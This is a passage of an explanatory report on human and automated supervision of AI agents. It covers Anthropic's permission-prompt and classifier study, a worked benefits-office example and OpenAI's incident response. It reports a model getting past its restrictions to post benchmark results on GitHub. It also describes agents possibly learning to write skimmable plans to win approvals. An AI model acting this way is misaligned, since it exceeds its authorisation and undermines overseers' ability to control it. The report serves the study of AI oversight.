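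Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers recruited by a research vendor. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a separate AI check that takes over approvals from the user.

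| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

A tired person clicking through every prompt is a very weak backup to the classifier. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

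These results probably understate what a programmer would catch in her own work. The testers weren't risking projects of their own, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic sells the product, and it didn't report how many safe commands each side blocked in this experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

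### Which actions need a person?

The office can reduce the number of prompts by deciding beforehand which actions justify one. The limits below are invented for the recheck of the 266 claims.

| Criterion | What to ask | Rule for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of authorisation | Did the office ask for this, or did the agent add it? | Stop if the agent tries to change any claim outside the 266. |
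| Reversibility | Can anyone fully undo it, and until when? | A person approves each payment. |
| Outside systems | Does the action reach anyone outside the office? | A person approves each email to an employer. |
| Spending | How much has the agent spent in total? | Pause at €15,000, even if a person approved every payment. |
| Personal data | Whose information is it, and who will see it? | Ask employers only for the missing payslip, and never attach the claim file. |

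The scope of an agent's task is easy to confuse with its access. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports Garman's view that an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer. But a caseworker who can open every claim in the office hasn't necessarily asked the agent to change them all. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a programmer asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of her code), the classifier should stop it from deleting the copies on a shared server, because she may have meant only those on her own computer.

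Claude Code decides which actions to check partly by whether they can be undone. It doesn't check file reads, or edits to files inside the project, because programmers can restore an earlier version. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. A benefits office couldn't leave all reading unchecked, because reading a stranger's medical letter can itself be harmful. A missed error also counts for more in the office's threshold formula when the action can't be undone, so a reviewer should stop a payment on weaker evidence than she would need to stop a draft.

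Suppose 27 of the agent's 3,200 actions are payments and 40 are emails to employers. If the reviewer has to approve or reject every action, at five seconds each, she will need about four and a half hours. In the same time, she could spend four minutes on each of the 67 payments and emails. Five seconds isn't long enough to open a payslip. If ten of the 67 are wrong and she catches 5% of the errors, like the testers late in a session, she will probably stop one or none. If four minutes with the payslip lets her catch 70%, which is an assumed figure, she will stop about seven.

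This arrangement depends on someone classifying the actions correctly. If the office treats a change of bank account as a routine edit, the agent can enter the wrong account without asking, and the later payment request will still show the right name and amount. Reviewing a random sample of the actions the agent takes without asking would help find such misclassifications.

The criteria can also change as evidence accumulates. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) describes an AWS report, based on interviews with 154 executives, that recommends starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom only after it proves reliable. Organisations should be able to withdraw that freedom.

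### What an agent log has to add

The override log described earlier has one output and one decision per case. For an agent, it also needs the following fields.

| Added field | Use | Example record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised task | Shows what the office asked for | Recheck 266 refusals on the new form and pay those who qualify |
| Agent and responsible person | Separates the agent's actions from the employee's | Agent A-3, working for R-07 |
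| Tool calls | Show each action and its result in order | Read payslip, calculated income of €900, prepared payment of €410 |
| Source of permission | Separates a person's decision from a standing rule or an automated check | R-07 approved at 15:20 |
| Action as shown | Shows what the person agreed to | "Pay €410 to claimant C-60117, account ending 82" |
| Reversibility at approval | Shows what someone could still undo | Office can cancel until 16:00 |
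| State after interruption | Shows what is finished, half-finished and untouched | Stopped at 15:41. 112 claims finished, one email sent but not recorded, 153 claims untouched |

Amazon gives each internal agent its own identity in its logs and records which employee it acts for, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to record what the agents do, Observer reports.

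The record of tool calls should come from the tools themselves, because an agent's own summary can omit a failure. The record also needs a separate field for the wording on the reviewer's screen. In Anthropic's experiment, the screen displayed a dangerous command that never ran, so a log of executed commands alone would not have shown the testers' mistakes. In live work, the danger is instead that the screen describes a harmful action as harmless.

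Whether a reviewer can reverse an agent's action depends on when she tries. If she approves a payment at 15:20 and it goes out at 16:00, she has 40 minutes to cancel it. After that, she can only ask for the money back. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it is stopped while sending an email and the log doesn't record this, whoever restarts the task may send the email twice.

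### How OpenAI changed its supervision after recorded incidents

OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the model then behaved in ways that tests before deployment hadn't revealed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model got past its restrictions and posted the results there.

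OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody could reverse that.

In other incidents, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user, who now has a better view of the model's actions, then inspects what happened and decides whether to continue.

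Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine. Some reviewers would have rated its severity by what it could have done.

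The case is a good example of recorded incidents leading to tests, a repair and a staged redeployment, as happened with the form fault, but it is weaker evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since redeployment, but it gave no detection rates, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the behaviour in the replays.

### Better support for reviewers, or fewer human approvals?

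Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can follow, and its user has to check them while doing her own work. She gets tired and starts approving by habit. Over time, she also loses skill at the underlying work. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper on the "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over on the rare occasions when she must.

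They also describe a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on approvals learns to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely. Rewarding a benefits system for every accepted recommendation carries the same risk.

Some of their remedies are familiar from other kinds of review, such as having reviewers make their own judgment first, planting errors for them to catch, and rotating them between tasks. They would also group related actions for review, and track whether reviewers disagree less or ask for less evidence as they tire. They warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines is that people judge a search engine's results after it returns them, but have to authorise an agent's actions while it works.

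Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people asked to approve an agent's actions over and over soon do it badly, as hospital staff stop responding to alarms that are usually false. He told The Register that "humans are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). According to Clubic, Amazon doesn't want to abolish human supervision, but it prefers automated rules about what agents may do when they act at high speed.

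Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes an AWS service, available in preview, that checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules people have approved. The check runs outside the agent, so the agent can't change it. A language model drafts the rules, and before anyone accepts a new rule, the software shows which past actions it would have blocked.

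Anthropic's experiment supports what both sides say about fatigue, since the testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds within a session. It can't show whether people lose skill over months. Users interrupt more as they gain experience, which is some evidence against the idea that they simply become passive, though harder tasks could explain the rise. The feedback loop is also unproven for agents, but the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so approvals would make poor training data.

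The 89% catch rate strongly supports automated checks, at least compared with people who approve everything one action at a time. But in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user could have said in a second whether they had. Anthropic says the classifier is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August post still recommends such review.

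Greenlight does not rely on guesses about consent, but it can enforce only the rules it has. If a rule limits payments to €500, a €410 payment to the wrong claimant would pass, however rigorous the mathematics behind the rule.

Amazon's own practice is more mixed than Brandwine's argument suggests. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that after a series of outages, Amazon required senior engineers to sign off on colleagues' AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed an agent's inaccurate advice, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The rule doesn't necessarily contradict Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer approves a whole change, which is more like the plans that Claude Code's users often reject than the commands they nearly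 always allow.

Anthropic similarly advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action. The Spanish guideline recommends almost the opposite for high-risk uses. Anthropic and Amazon profit when agents work with fewer interruptions, but their critics accept much of the same design. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, provided the remaining human decisions get enough time and attention.

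The benefits office could therefore run an automated check on all 3,200 actions and have its reviewer look only at the plan, the payments and the emails. It should plant dangerous actions to test both the check and the reviewer. An analyst quoted by Observer similarly says that when a cloud company supplies both the agent and its controls, customers need independent ways to test them. Somebody also has to approve the rules, and a manager who receives forty machine-drafted rules may read them no more carefully than the testers read their prompts.
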